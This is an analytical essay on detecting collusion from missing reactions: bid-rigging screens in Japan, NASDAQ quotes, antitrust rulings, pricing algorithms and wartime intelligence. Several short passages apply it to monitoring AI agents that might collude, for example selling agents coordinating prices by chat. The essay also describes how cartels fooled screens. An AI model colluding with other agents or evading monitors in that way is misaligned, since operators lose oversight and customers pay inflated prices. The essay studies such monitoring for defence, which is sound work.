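A data set may include both rigged and competitive auctions, so Chassang and colleagues calculate the largest share of bids that could have been competitive. Their main example is the city of Tsuchiura, because earlier research had found evidence of collusion in its auctions before October 2009. Raising bids there by 0.08% would hardly have changed how often a firm won. They conclude from this alone, with 95% confidence, that at most 87% of the bids were competitive.

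A 2% cut, by contrast, would have raised a firm's chance of winning in Tsuchiura from 22.6% to 66.2%. That cut would have increased the expected profit of a firm bidding 100 unless its cost was at least about 97, in which case the extra contracts would not have made up for the lower price. But a firm with such a thin margin had an especially strong reason to raise its bid, since even a small increase would have added a lot to its profit. High costs could therefore explain why firms didn't cut their bids, but they make it harder to explain why firms didn't raise them. When Chassang and colleagues considered both changes together, and assumed that every firm's price was at least 2.5% above its cost, the maximum competitive share fell to 40%.

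That figure depends on the assumed minimum markup. Earlier studies of American highway contracts, cited in the paper, estimated markups from 0.1% to about 26%, so some honest firms may well earn less than 2.5%. The 87% figure doesn't depend on a minimum markup.

The gap is also less informative when many firms are pooled. Across all the auctions in either set, the test of small increases alone found very little non-competitive bidding, probably because honest bids partly filled the gap that rigged ones left. Chassang and colleagues then tested the 30 most active firms in each set individually, using both changes and the same minimum markup. They could rule out fully competitive bidding for 18 of the 30 city firms and 24 of the 30 ministry firms.

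### Known cartels and innocent explanations

The ministry data include four groups of firms that the Japan Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition authority, implicated in bid rigging. The groups worked on electric traffic signs, the upper parts of bridges, pre-stressed concrete and floodgates. All four showed the gap before the investigations began, and afterwards it disappeared for all but the concrete suppliers. Unlike the others, those firms initially denied the charges, and they seem to have kept colluding for some time.

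The gap is also much clearer among bids above 90% of the reserve price than among bids below 80%, which fits collusion because cartels aim to raise prices. Neither comparison proves that a firm with a gap in its bids was in a cartel, but an innocent explanation has to account for both.

Rounding can't easily explain the gap. If firms bid in round numbers, the gap should appear at every price level and both before and after an investigation. Chassang and colleagues also removed the winning bid from each auction, measured the margins between the remaining bids, and found no gap. Renegotiating the price later doesn't explain the original gap either, because the contracts tie payment for extra work to the original bid.

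Random mistakes would fill the gap with scattered bids. Limited capacity makes winning a contract more costly to a firm, which should have encouraged it to bid higher. If a firm wanted contracts for the experience, it should have been eager to cut its price by 2%. Consistently wrong beliefs are harder to rule out, because a firm that always expects its rivals to bid closer than they do will leave a gap without colluding. Japanese bidders could use the published bids to correct such a belief, but firms elsewhere may not get that information.

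The reason a cartel would leave the gap is less obvious. Cover bidders have a reason to bid well above the chosen firm, to make sure it wins, but the chosen firm could then raise its own bid a little and still win. Secrecy inside the cartel may explain the gap. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner studied a detected cartel that hid the planned winning bid from the designated losers whenever it feared that one of them might cheat. A loser that doesn't know the winning bid can't easily undercut it. It also has to bid well above the range where the winning bid might fall, which could produce a gap. Their model, fitted to the cartel's bids, suggests that randomising the winning bid and keeping it secret may have raised profits by about 56%.

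Bid rigging also seems to have been common in Japanese construction, which matters for the base rate of collusion. In *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022) examined about 42,000 national government auctions worth some $40 billion. They looked at the second round of bidding, which is held when every first bid exceeds a secret reserve price. More than 1,000 firms behaved in ways inconsistent with competition, and those firms won about 15,000 of the projects.

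### Safe tests

A *screen* is a statistical test that flags conduct that is hard to reconcile with competition. Authorities in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom use screens on bidding data, mostly to decide whom to investigate, since prosecutors can't rely on statistics alone.

A badly chosen screen can help a cartel. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two firms that have the same costs and a discount factor of 0.4. They are too impatient to collude by themselves, which would require a discount factor of at least 1/2. A regulator announces that it will look for sudden jumps in the winning price, a common sign that a cartel has formed or collapsed, and will heavily penalise both firms if it finds one. The firms now start by bidding at the reserve price. If either undercuts, the other responds by pricing at cost,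 the winning price jumps, and both pay the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, it deters both firms from undercutting, which the threat of pricing at cost could not do alone.

Ortner and colleagues recommend *safe tests* instead. A test is safe if a firm that bids competitively is almost certain to pass given enough data. This must hold for every combination of costs and information that the regulator thinks possible, even if all the other firms are colluding. The test for missing bids is safe because the argument behind it doesn't depend on the firm's costs or what it knows about its rivals.

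A cartel can't use a safe test to threaten its members, since a member that leaves the cartel and bids competitively will pass. In a 2025 appendix to the study, Ortner, Chassang and Kawai show that such a firm can always keep its expected loss to at most the penalty multiplied by the small chance of a false alarm. The threat disappears as data accumulate and false alarms become rarer.

Safe tests are also easy to combine. A test that flags any firm failing at least one of several safe tests is still safe. A regulator can start with a simple but unsafe screen, such as one for unusually high prices, and investigate only the firms that also fail a safe test.

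Because of this caution, a pass is weak evidence of honesty. A firm passes if any competitive explanation fits its bids, even an odd one. Suppose 1% of competitive firms and 30% of colluding firms fail. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 30. A pass has a ratio of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, so it would lower a 20% probability of collusion only to about 15%.

Cartels may also learn to pass these tests. In the model of Ortner and colleagues, any cartel that survives a safe test with a severe enough penalty has adjusted its bids so that it almost never fails. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then close to 1, so a pass is almost no evidence either way.

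A failure isn't quite proof of collusion either, since a firm that keeps misjudging its rivals can also fail.

### The missing quotes on NASDAQ

The best-known case of missing prices comes from the American stock market NASDAQ. Its dealers offered to buy each stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, earning the difference, called the *spread*. In the early 1990s they quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994), found that odd eighths, such as 1/8 and 3/8, were almost entirely absent from the quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple.

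If every dealer quotes only even eighths, the spread is always at least 25 cents. A dealer could have offered customers a better price by moving its quote one eighth, and we would expect competing dealers to do so at least some of the time. Christie and Schultz therefore asked whether the dealers were implicitly colluding to keep spreads wide.

One innocent explanation is that traders settle on coarse prices because haggling over small amounts takes time. Christie and Schultz found that neither this nor differences in trading activity could explain the pattern. Another explanation is that brokers often sent their orders to a favoured dealer, who only had to match the best price on the market. A dealer who offered a better price might then have gained little business, which would make the missing quotes weaker evidence of coordination.

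The dealers' response to publicity was harder to explain innocently. Newspapers reported the findings in late May 1994, and an early draft of *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2023) cites a follow-up study that found dealers' quotes changed immediately. Dealers in Microsoft and several other large stocks began using odd eighths almost at once, and spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. Neither the cost of haggling nor the brokers' routing habits had changed that week. A harmless custom that dealers dropped only because it suddenly looked bad would hardly have kept spreads nearly twice as wide. The research became the basis for what *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) calls a landmark antitrust case.

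### Qualified firms that do not bid

Procurement officials can look for some missing reactions without statistics. One well-known warning sign is that qualified firms refrain from bidding. *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2024) cites a US Department of Justice guide to detecting collusion in post-disaster rebuilding projects for this sign. The OECD's guidelines on bid rigging, first issued in 2009, describe a narrower version, in which regular suppliers fail to bid for a contract they would normally want but continue to bid for others.

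The OECD's version is better evidence because a firm that has merely lost interest in public work, or has no staff to spare, would tend to stay away from every auction.

Honest firms also have good reasons not to bid. Preparing a bid for a Californian highway contract costs between 2.2% and 3.9% of the estimated price of the work, according to a study that Ortner and colleagues cite. On a $1 million contract, that is at least $22,000. If ten equally matched firms bid, and the winner makes $100,000 before the cost of bidding, each can expect only $10,000, so several would be better off not bidding. An official who finds only three bids for such a contract learns little without knowing which firms stayed away and whether they usually do.

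Some purchasing rules discourage cartels from withholding bids. North Carolina, for instance, requires at least three competitive bids for construction and repair contracts. A cartel bidding there has to submit cover bids, so the missing reaction is a serious bid. Officials who only count bidders won't notice its absence.

A lack of protests from losing firms is a weaker sign of collusion. A member of a bidding ring has no reason to challenge an award it agreed to. But a protest costs money and may annoy a customer the firm hopes to work for again, so most honest losers will probably stay silent too.

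### What firms did when they learned of a screen

In Kawai and Nakabayashi's experiment, construction firms learned that their bids looked rigged. The firms bid in auctions held by the same Japanese ministry, which by then judged bids on quality as well as price. Each bid's score was its quality rating divided by its price, and the highest score won.

Their screen compares firms that almost tied. Under competition, a firm in a near-tie is as likely to win as to lose, so narrow winners and narrow losers should ask the same price on average. A cartel can break this pattern when it gives a contract to a firm with a low quality rating, because the better-rated members then have to ask for much more money to be sure of losing. Nippo, a large paving company, was prosecuted for bid rigging. In the auctions it entered before the investigation, narrow losers asked for about 3.7% more than winners.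 Afterwards the difference was about 0.2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

Kawai and Nakabayashi applied the screen to just over 4,000 firms and, after checking the plots by eye, selected 240 whose bids looked clearly non-competitive. They estimate that fewer than 2% of these were false alarms, if their visual check was at least as reliable as a purely statistical cut-off. They then sorted the firms into 26 groups whose members often bid together, chose half of the groups at random, and wrote to the 107 firms in those groups in February 2019. Each letter explained the screen, showed Nippo's results next to the firm's own, and asked whether such screens could help the firm comply with the law.

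| Price difference between narrow losers and winners | Before the letters | After the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that received a letter | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Firms that did not | 1.9% | 1.4% |

*Estimates for the firms flagged by the comparison of prices.*

The firms that received letters mostly stopped failing the test. Only about 5% of the possible random assignments would have produced a relative fall this large by chance. A companion test comparing the scores of firms that asked for nearly the same price moved in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. The evidence that the letters changed how firms bid is good but not overwhelming.

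There was little sign that the firms had begun to compete. Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price, whereas the end of a cartel usually brings a clear fall in prices. Losing firms also became more likely to bid above the reserve price, where they had no chance of winning. Kawai and Nakabayashi explain that a cartel must move the losing bids away from the winning one to pass the screen without lowering the winning price. A bid above the reserve price does this because it receives the minimum quality rating, or none, and so no longer counts as a near-tie.

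In their 2023 draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi also compared how much work narrow winners and narrow losers had recently won. Under competition, the two groups should have won the same amount on average. Narrow winners had won less than narrow losers, both before and after the letters, as one would expect if the firms were taking turns winning contracts.

The firms had escaped one screen by making another warning sign more visible, since a bid that can't win is hardly different from no bid. Ortner and colleagues suspect that the gap above winning bids also comes from attempts to evade screens. Many regulators flag auctions in which the bids are unusually close together, and a cartel can avoid this by telling its losers to bid well above the winner. In about 400 auctions in Tsuchiura, bidders avoided both near-ties and winning bids close to the reserve price, which would have kept them clear of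 such a screen. This evidence is only suggestive, because Ortner and colleagues don't list Japan among the countries that use screens, so it is unclear what these bidders were trying to avoid. They may have worried that a city official would notice nearly identical bids.

If a cartel refills the gap by having its losers bid just above the winner, each loser could have won many more contracts by cutting its price slightly, and a test for missed price cuts can detect that. To pass both tests, the cartel may have to lower its prices. Ortner and colleagues show that even one safe test can have this effect. In their example, two firms profit most when both bid exactly the reserve price, but frequent near-ties fail a safe test when preparing a bid costs money. If the firms are only just patient enough to collude, giving up profit to pass the test makes their collusion collapse.

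A monitor also has to decide how much to reveal. In theory, a safe test does not help cartels even when they know exactly how it works. But the experiment shows that firms that know about a screen can still hide the evidence while buyers keep paying the same prices. In their 2023 draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi advised regulators to be careful about sharing details when firms can easily conceal a violation. They also contrast the private letters, from which the construction firms learned mainly which pattern to avoid, with the newspaper reports about NASDAQ. The dealers learned from those reports that the public was watching, and their conduct really changed afterward.

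## When courts treat a failure to compete or object as agreement

A screen can suggest that firms aren't competing, but a court usually has to find that they agreed not to. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids any "contract, combination . . . , or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade, and judges read those words as requiring an agreement. Harrington notes that plaintiffs have almost never proved an agreement without evidence that the firms communicated. When there is no incriminating email or cooperative witness, plaintiffs often point to something the firms didn't do.

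### Phone companies that stayed at home

The best-known American ruling on this kind of evidence is the Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone business, which became a set of regional monopolies. By the time of the case, mergers had left four companies that allegedly controlled at least 90% of local service in the 48 contiguous states. In 1996 Congress required the regional companies to share their networks with newcomers and allowed them to enter one another's territories. None entered another's territory in any significant way.

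William Twombly and Lawrence Marcus sued on behalf of subscribers. They argued that the companies must have agreed to stay out of each other's territories, because a neighbouring territory was an especially attractive opportunity for a company that already knew the business. They also quoted Richard Notebaert, the chief executive of one of the four companies, who had said that competing in another company's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar" but that didn't make it right.

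The Court dismissed the case by seven votes to two, before the plaintiffs could demand any documents. Justice Souter, writing for the majority, accepted that in a traditionally unregulated industry that is easy to enter, such sparse competition could well signify an illegal agreement. But here he saw "an obvious alternative explanation". The companies had always been monopolies and liked it that way, so each stayed in its own territory and expected its neighbours to do the same.

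Entry was also less attractive than the plaintiffs claimed. A newcomer depended on the local company's network, and the plaintiffs themselves had described how hard the local companies made it for newcomers to compete. They hadn't alleged that entry would pay better than the companies' other projects. In the same newspaper article, Notebaert had said that entering on those terms was not a sustainable business model. A phone company acting independently would probably have stayed in its own territory too, so the expected reaction rate was low.

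Under *Twombly*, a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest an agreement, not just facts consistent with one. Souter described parallel conduct as consistent with conspiracy but "just as much in line with" independent business strategy, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 1. The plaintiffs had to show a reasonable expectation of finding evidence of an agreement, but not that an agreement was probable. The majority set this threshold largely because of the cost of *discovery*, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Discovery can account for as much as 90% of the cost of a lawsuit, and the threat of it can push innocent firms to settle.

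Justice Stevens dissented. He was willing to presume that the companies had acted independently, but he objected to deciding the matter on their lawyers' word. He thought Notebaert might have meant that entry would be profitable but the companies had agreed not to try it, and that Notebaert should be asked. Stevens would have denied the plaintiffs massive discovery, but he would have required the companies to answer the charge and let the plaintiffs question Notebaert and at least one executive from each of the other companies.

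A monitor of AI agents can often do as Stevens proposed. If the agents' logs already exist, searching them costs far less than years of discovery.

### Plus factors

Lawyers use the term *plus factors* for the additional circumstances that let a court infer an agreement from parallel conduct. According to *Conscious Parallelism and Price Fixing*, the one courts consider most often is whether the firms had legitimate business reasons of their own. If they can't show any, a court may infer that they agreed. Conduct against self-interest is strong evidence because a firm that gives up profit it could have had by acting alone is probably counting on others to do the same.

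*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is the classic example. A Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients. The chain asked them to require the cheaper cinemas that showed films after their first run to charge at least 25 cents for the best films and stop showing those films in double bills. A distributor that imposed these terms alone risked losing business to the others, but all of them could profit if they acted together. The distributors imposed the restrictions in several Texas cities, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement without direct evidence that they had discussed the matter with each other.

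The Court also relied on the distributors' failure to call as witnesses the executives who would have known whether an agreement existed. Because an innocent distributor would have had strong reason to call them to deny it, and could easily have done so, the Court inferred that their testimony would have been unfavourable.

*Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) shows the limits of this reasoning. A suburban cinema near Baltimore asked the distributors for first-run films, and they all refused. Each could explain its refusal by the larger revenue it expected from downtown cinemas. The jury found for the distributors, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the verdict stand. In the Court's later summary of the ruling, a jury may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but such behaviour doesn't conclusively establish one.

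In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused their Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to drive them out of business with low prices. The Supreme Court doubted that firms would accept losses for so long with so little prospect of recovering them. It held that plaintiffs can get to trial only with evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the defendants acted independently. Plaintiffs don't have to rule out every innocent explanation, but conspiracy must be a reasonable inference when compared with those explanations. A conspiracy that makes little economic sense is unlikely to begin with, so it takes more evidence to make it believable.

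### A missing price cut that needed no explanation

The Seventh Circuit's *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015) shows that a missing reaction can be suspicious enough to start a case without being strong enough evidence to win it. Customers accused four American mobile carriers of fixing the price of text messages billed individually. Between 2005 and late 2008, all four carriers raised this price from as little as 2 cents to 20 cents, in ten steps.

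In 2010 the same court had let the case proceed, partly because the carriers had allegedly raised prices while their costs were falling steeply. Lower costs make each extra sale more profitable, so a competitor should be tempted to cut its price slightly and take customers from the others. The plaintiffs also alleged, as plus factors, that the four carriers had 90% of the market and exchanged price information at trade association meetings. They further alleged that the carriers had all at once replaced a variety of complicated prices with a uniform structure, then raised prices by a third.

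Three years of discovery produced two emails that the plaintiffs considered conclusive evidence of an agreement. In one, a T-Mobile executive called the latest price increase "colusive". In the other, the same executive wrote that the other carriers' price increases didn't mean T-Mobile had to follow. The carriers won without a trial. Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the 2015 opinion, took the second email as evidence against an agreement, because under an agreement T-Mobile would have had to follow, or would at least have been under great pressure to.

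Panner (2018), a lawyer who represented one of the carriers, argues in *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep* that there wasn't even tacit collusion. Panner asks whether the first firm to raise its price needed the others to follow. If five firms sell identical goods and have spare capacity, a firm that raises its price alone loses sales to the other four, and those four give up the extra sales if they raise their prices too. But few customers chose a mobile carrier by its price for single text messages. T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint for most of the period, and one of its executives said that having the lowest messaging rates hadn't improved its market share.

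Panner was not a neutral observer, but the price difference between T-Mobile and Sprint is good evidence. Very little happened when one carrier charged less, so an independent carrier had no strong reason to undercut the others. As Panner admits, independent pricing fits less well with the fact that the first carrier to go from 15 to 20 cents did so only after its rivals had reached 15. If it needed them to reach 15 first, the increases were less independent than they looked.

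### Posner against Turner, and then against himself

In the 2015 opinion, Posner wrote that the Sherman Act "imposes no duty on firms to compete" in price. For decades before that, he had wanted courts to treat tacit collusion as illegal.

The dispute began with a 1962 article by Donald Turner, then the leading authority on antitrust law. A firm with only a few rivals has to consider how they will respond to its prices. Turner held that firms that each do this rationally and on their own haven't made an agreement, even if prices end up high. He also thought there was no workable remedy. Judge Stephen Breyer later made the same point by asking how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

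According to Panner, Posner's 1969 reply rested on two grounds. The economist George Stigler had shown that rational firms in a market with few sellers don't necessarily arrive at the monopoly price, which suggested that reaching it takes some coordination. Posner also thought a remedy would be easier to find than Turner believed. As *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* summarises the proposal, courts would use economic evidence to uncover tacit collusion and then apply the ordinary penalties of Section 1. In a 2002 case about corn syrup, Posner's court still noted that the wording of Section 1 was broad enough to cover a purely tacit agreement, although the court required proof of actual communication.

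In 2013 the law professor Louis Kaplow published a book that praised Posner's article and argued for judging firms by the economic effects of their conduct. Posner reviewed the book and sided with Turner. Hylton, another law professor, observes that the 1969 article and the 2015 opinion suggest very different ways of enforcing the same statute. Kaplow (2024) complains that later writers cite Posner's early work without really engaging with it.

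Posner's new argument illustrates missing competition with customers known as sleepers, who never shop around. If no seller offers discounts to its rivals' sleepers because each fears retaliation, that is tacit collusion, and it keeps prices high. But if it were illegal, a court would have to order the sellers to compete for each other's customers and decide how vigorously they had to do it. A new firm that charged the going price could also be guilty, which might discourage firms from entering the markets where they are most needed.

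These objections are mostly about what a court could order, so they don't show that economic evidence is useless for detecting tacit collusion. A company that runs several AI agents can retrain, separate or replace them without proving that they agreed to anything, so Turner's problem matters much less to it. It still has to distinguish collusion from independent conduct that looks the same.

### The missing objection in European law

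European Union law forbids anticompetitive agreements and *concerted practices*, a looser form of coordination. A firm can get into trouble under this law by receiving information and saying nothing. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Inadvertent Collusion in E-Commerce* (2016) explains that if a firm receives sensitive information from a competitor, even passively, and stays in the market, courts presume that it takes the information into account. A firm that doesn't want to take part should *publicly distance* itself from the coordination or report it to the authorities.

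The *Eturas* case tested this rule on a message sent through software. Lithuanian travel agencies shared an online booking system called E-TURAS. Its administrator sent them a message about limiting discounts, and the system then capped discounts at 3%. According to the law firm K&L Gates, the Lithuanian competition authority concluded that the agencies had tacitly approved the plan because they kept using the system without objecting. Some agencies replied that they had never received or read the message. A Lithuanian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could presume that the agencies knew about the message.

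The Court of Justice answered in January 2016 that sending a message does not prove that anybody read it. The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania, which had asked the question, reports that the presumption of innocence prevents a court from inferring awareness from the sending alone. But if other "objective and consistent" evidence points the same way, a court may presume that an agency knew, as long as the agency can rebut that presumption. Willkie's *The Court Rules on the Burden of Proof* (2016) adds that the agency can't be required to take "excessive or unrealistic" steps to do so.

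| What the evidence shows about an agency | What a court may conclude |
|---|---|
| The administrator sent it the message | Too little to show that the agency knew |
| The administrator sent it the message, and other evidence suggests that the agency knew | The agency knew, unless it can rebut this |
| It knew, kept using the system and did not object | It took part, unless it can rebut this |
| It knew, and publicly distanced itself or reported the plan | It has rebutted the presumption |

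*The reasoning in* Eturas*, from the weakest evidence to a successful defence.*

Steptoe's *Cartel Liability in the Online Space Requires More Than a Sent E-Mail* explains that the cap could help show that agencies that knew about the message had tacitly agreed. Lexgo's *Court of Justice clarified the concept of a concerted practice* notes that the cap alone was not evidence of participation by an agency that didn't know. The administrator had imposed the cap, so an agency could comply without making any decision.

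The Court of Justice also said that a clear objection to the administrator could be enough. The agencies didn't have to write to every competitor, because they couldn't see who else had received the message. An agency could also defend itself through its conduct, by showing that it had systematically given discounts above the cap.

Silence is much better evidence of collusion when agencies know they have a duty to object. Suppose colluding agencies never object, and only 20% of honest agencies would object to such a message without a legal duty. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.80, or 1.25. If the duty raises the honest agencies' rate to 90%, the ratio becomes 10. But if only half of the honest agencies read the message, just 45% of them object and the ratio falls to about 1.8. Most of the evidential value of silence therefore depends on whether the agencies were aware of the message,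 and the Court of Justice placed the burden of proof on that point.

The European rule helps courts interpret silence, but it also in effect imposes a duty to object. An agency that knew of the plan and carried on without objecting could be liable even if it had never contacted another agency. An operator could give AI agents a similar duty to report any proposal to collude. An agent that read such a proposal and didn't report it would have broken a rule, whether or not it was secretly working with another agent.

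### Pricing software and California's AB 325

Most pricing software recommends a price to each client separately, rather than announcing a common plan as the E-TURAS administrator did. American courts have disagreed about what to infer when competitors use the same product. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let renters proceed with a lawsuit against landlords who used software from RealPage. The renters alleged that each landlord gave RealPage confidential data, knowing that it would collect the same data from competitors and use it all to recommend rents. As in *Interstate Circuit*, sharing the data makes more sense for a landlord who expects the others to do the same.

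In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The court held that the separate licences didn't restrain competition between the hotels. On appeal, the plaintiffs no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with each other.

California has since changed its own law through AB 325, which was enacted in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A complaint under the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust statute, now needs only facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action" (CalMatters, *AB 325*, 2025). According to the Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763*, this rule covers every collusion claim under the act, including those that don't involve algorithms, and legislative committee notes describe it as a rejection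 of *Twombly*.

The change may be smaller than that suggests. The Supreme Court itself used the word "plausible" in *Twombly*. The phrase about excluding independent action comes from the test for later stages of a case, although the trial judge in *Twombly* had applied it to the complaint. AB 325 clearly forbids what that judge did, but the phone customers' complaint also failed the plausibility test, so it might fail again in California. The new rule should help most when plaintiffs have some plus factors but can't yet answer every innocent explanation. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) treats as an open question whether federal courts will apply the rule.

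AB 325 also makes it illegal to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce someone into adopting the price it recommends. Legislators dropped a provision from an earlier version that would have let a court presume an unlawful agreement in certain cases, such as when a supplier gave two or more firms an algorithm for setting prices in the same market and they used it. The final version probably would not cover two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high, since there is no conspiracy or coercion.

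### Harrington's proposal to test the algorithm

The same gap exists in European law. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines a "Digital Eye" scenario, in which self-learning algorithms coordinate prices without human input or an explicit agreement. The *Eturas* rule is of little help here, because a firm that doesn't know what its algorithm is doing can hardly be expected to distance itself from that conduct.

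Harrington argues that such collusion is also lawful in the United States. If two managers separately buy learning programs and neither foresees that the programs will collude, the managers have no mutual understanding. If the programs receive only prices, sales and other ordinary market data, they also haven't communicated in any way that a court would recognise. Harrington doubts that a court would accept the argument that the programs themselves have reached an understanding. The US Department of Justice similarly wrote in 2017 that firms that independently adopt the same pricing algorithm are unlikely to be liable.

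Gosselin and colleagues, lawyers whom Harrington quotes, disagree. They argue that ignorance is no defence, because programmers can build compliance with the Sherman Act into the software. Harrington replies that current law only requires programs not to communicate in ways that would be illegal for managers, so they could still coordinate through their prices.

This argument applies less well to language-model agents, which often exchange messages in ordinary language. Harrington accepts that programs would break the law if they coordinated through messages unrelated to competition. If two selling agents discuss their prices in a chat, the chat may be the evidence of communication that courts usually look for, and the missing price cut would support it.

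For pricing programs that don't communicate with each other, Harrington proposes banning certain algorithms, regardless of how the firms came to use them. Courts forbid the communication that leads to collusion, rather than collusion itself, because they can't see a manager's strategy. That reason doesn't apply to an algorithm, because investigators can read and test its code.

In a market with two firms and two possible prices, one collusive program charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. An investigator can test it by entering a history in which both prices were high, then changing only the rival's price to low. The collusive program lowers its own price in response, while a program that always charges the low price doesn't react. In this simple market, the law could ban every program that takes the rival's past prices into account.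 Harrington warns that real markets would need a more careful definition, since honest sellers also have good reasons to watch their rivals' prices.

Reading the code would often not be enough, because many learning algorithms contain no pricing rule that a person could extract. Investigators would then have to rely on tests, which would help only if trained algorithms punish price cuts in a way that tests can detect.

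Harrington suggests judging a proposed ban by its likelihood ratio, the share of collusive algorithms it would catch divided by the share of competitive algorithms it would catch by mistake. This ratio can vary greatly with the property the ban targets. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of collusive algorithms and 45% of competitive ones lower their prices after a rival does. Banning all algorithms that do this would have a ratio of 2. A ban limited to algorithms that sacrifice short-run profit to punish a rival might catch 60% of collusive algorithms and 2% of competitive ones, for a ratio of 30.

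The highest ratio isn't always the best choice, though. A ban that catches 1% of collusive algorithms and 0.01% of competitive ones has a ratio of 100 but misses 99% of the collusive ones. A broad ban also does harm, because pricing algorithms help firms estimate demand and adjust quickly to changes in stock. Harrington acknowledges that if every feature that helps algorithms collude is equally useful for honest pricing, no ban will have a high ratio, and the law will either catch almost nobody or discourage competition.

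## Silences that intelligence services read and misread

A court can order firms to hand over documents, and an investigator with access to a pricing algorithm can test it. But intelligence analysts often have to judge from a distance, and the people they watch may go silent on purpose. The missing event is usually routine, such as a radio message, rather than a reaction to a rival, but the likelihood ratio applies in the same way.

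### Fission papers that stopped appearing

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without being struck. Physicists in several countries were publishing on fission at the time. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged the military use of atomic energy and cited numerous recent papers, most from abroad. Anyone who followed the field had good reason to expect more papers on fission.

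By 1942 Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb.

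He was right. Britain and the United States were working on a bomb, and the bookseller Ptak notes that the American journal *Physical Review* had stopped printing such papers for national security reasons.

The inference was good because the silence was selective. If the war had simply disrupted publishing, papers on other subjects should have become scarcer too, and physicists were unlikely to lose interest in fission all at once. But the silence was better evidence of secrecy than of a bomb, because a government might have restricted fission research as a precaution before anybody knew whether a bomb was possible.

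Ptak quotes a claim that the lack of any American response to the discovery of spontaneous fission also helped convince the Soviets. This silence is weaker evidence because, as Ptak points out, the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany in 1939, which gave Americans a separate reason not to reply.

Flyorov's letter was only one of several warnings. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. The secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, distrusted these reports because, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, he suspected a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. The missing papers were evidence against such a ploy, because feeding false reports to spies is much easier than getting a whole field of physicists to stop publishing. Stalin started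 a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. According to an archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the programme, both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports prodded Stalin to act.

### Messages without mistakes

Britain set up the Special Operations Executive (SOE) in 1940 to support sabotage and subversion in occupied countries. Its agents coded their radio messages by hand, often in a hurry because German direction-finding cars might be closing in. A coding mistake could make a message unreadable, and Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, spent much of his time trying to decipher such messages.

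Rouse (1998), reviewing Marks's memoir, reports that early in 1943 about 20% of messages were arriving indecipherable. These came from every country except the Netherlands. Malcher's *Dutch Resistance 1941-43* quotes Marks's recollection that "we had never received an indecipherable message from Holland" that was caused by coding mistakes.

If the Dutch agents had made mistakes at the usual rate, the chance of ten readable messages in a row would have been about 11%, and the chance of fifty about one in 70,000. These figures assume that each message was equally likely to go wrong, but some agents were more careful than others. Still, it would be strange for every agent in one country to be that careful. Marks suspected that the Germans had captured the agents and were sending the messages themselves, without the fear and haste that caused mistakes elsewhere.

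They were. German intelligence was using captured radios to send London false information, and scores of agents parachuted straight into German hands.

Marks also had evidence from a *planted test*, a provocation that a monitor inserts to see how the other side responds. According to h2g2's *Between Silk and Cyanide*, an SOE operator ended a transmission to the Netherlands with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", and the operator at the other end replied "HH". This was much better evidence than another flawless message, because unusually careful agents could have sent the flawless messages, but a Dutch resistance agent had little reason to sign off like a German.

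The reply convinced Marks but not his superiors. Malcher writes that SOE's Dutch Section rejected Marks's concerns and went on sending agents, weapons and sabotage supplies. The section could have answered that its agents were well trained, or that a tired operator had echoed what he heard. In an article on the affair, van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would diagnose "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred line of thought. He adds that other SOE sections missed signs of captured radios.

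The section also had a great deal to lose by accepting Marks's conclusion, because it would have had to give up one of SOE's few apparent successes. Van der Mandele counts only two other major assets that SOE could point to before March 1943, in France and Norway. The Los Angeles Times' *British Code Master of WWII Is Haunted by Successes, Failures* reports that SOE's rival, the intelligence agency MI6, wanted to suppress SOE.

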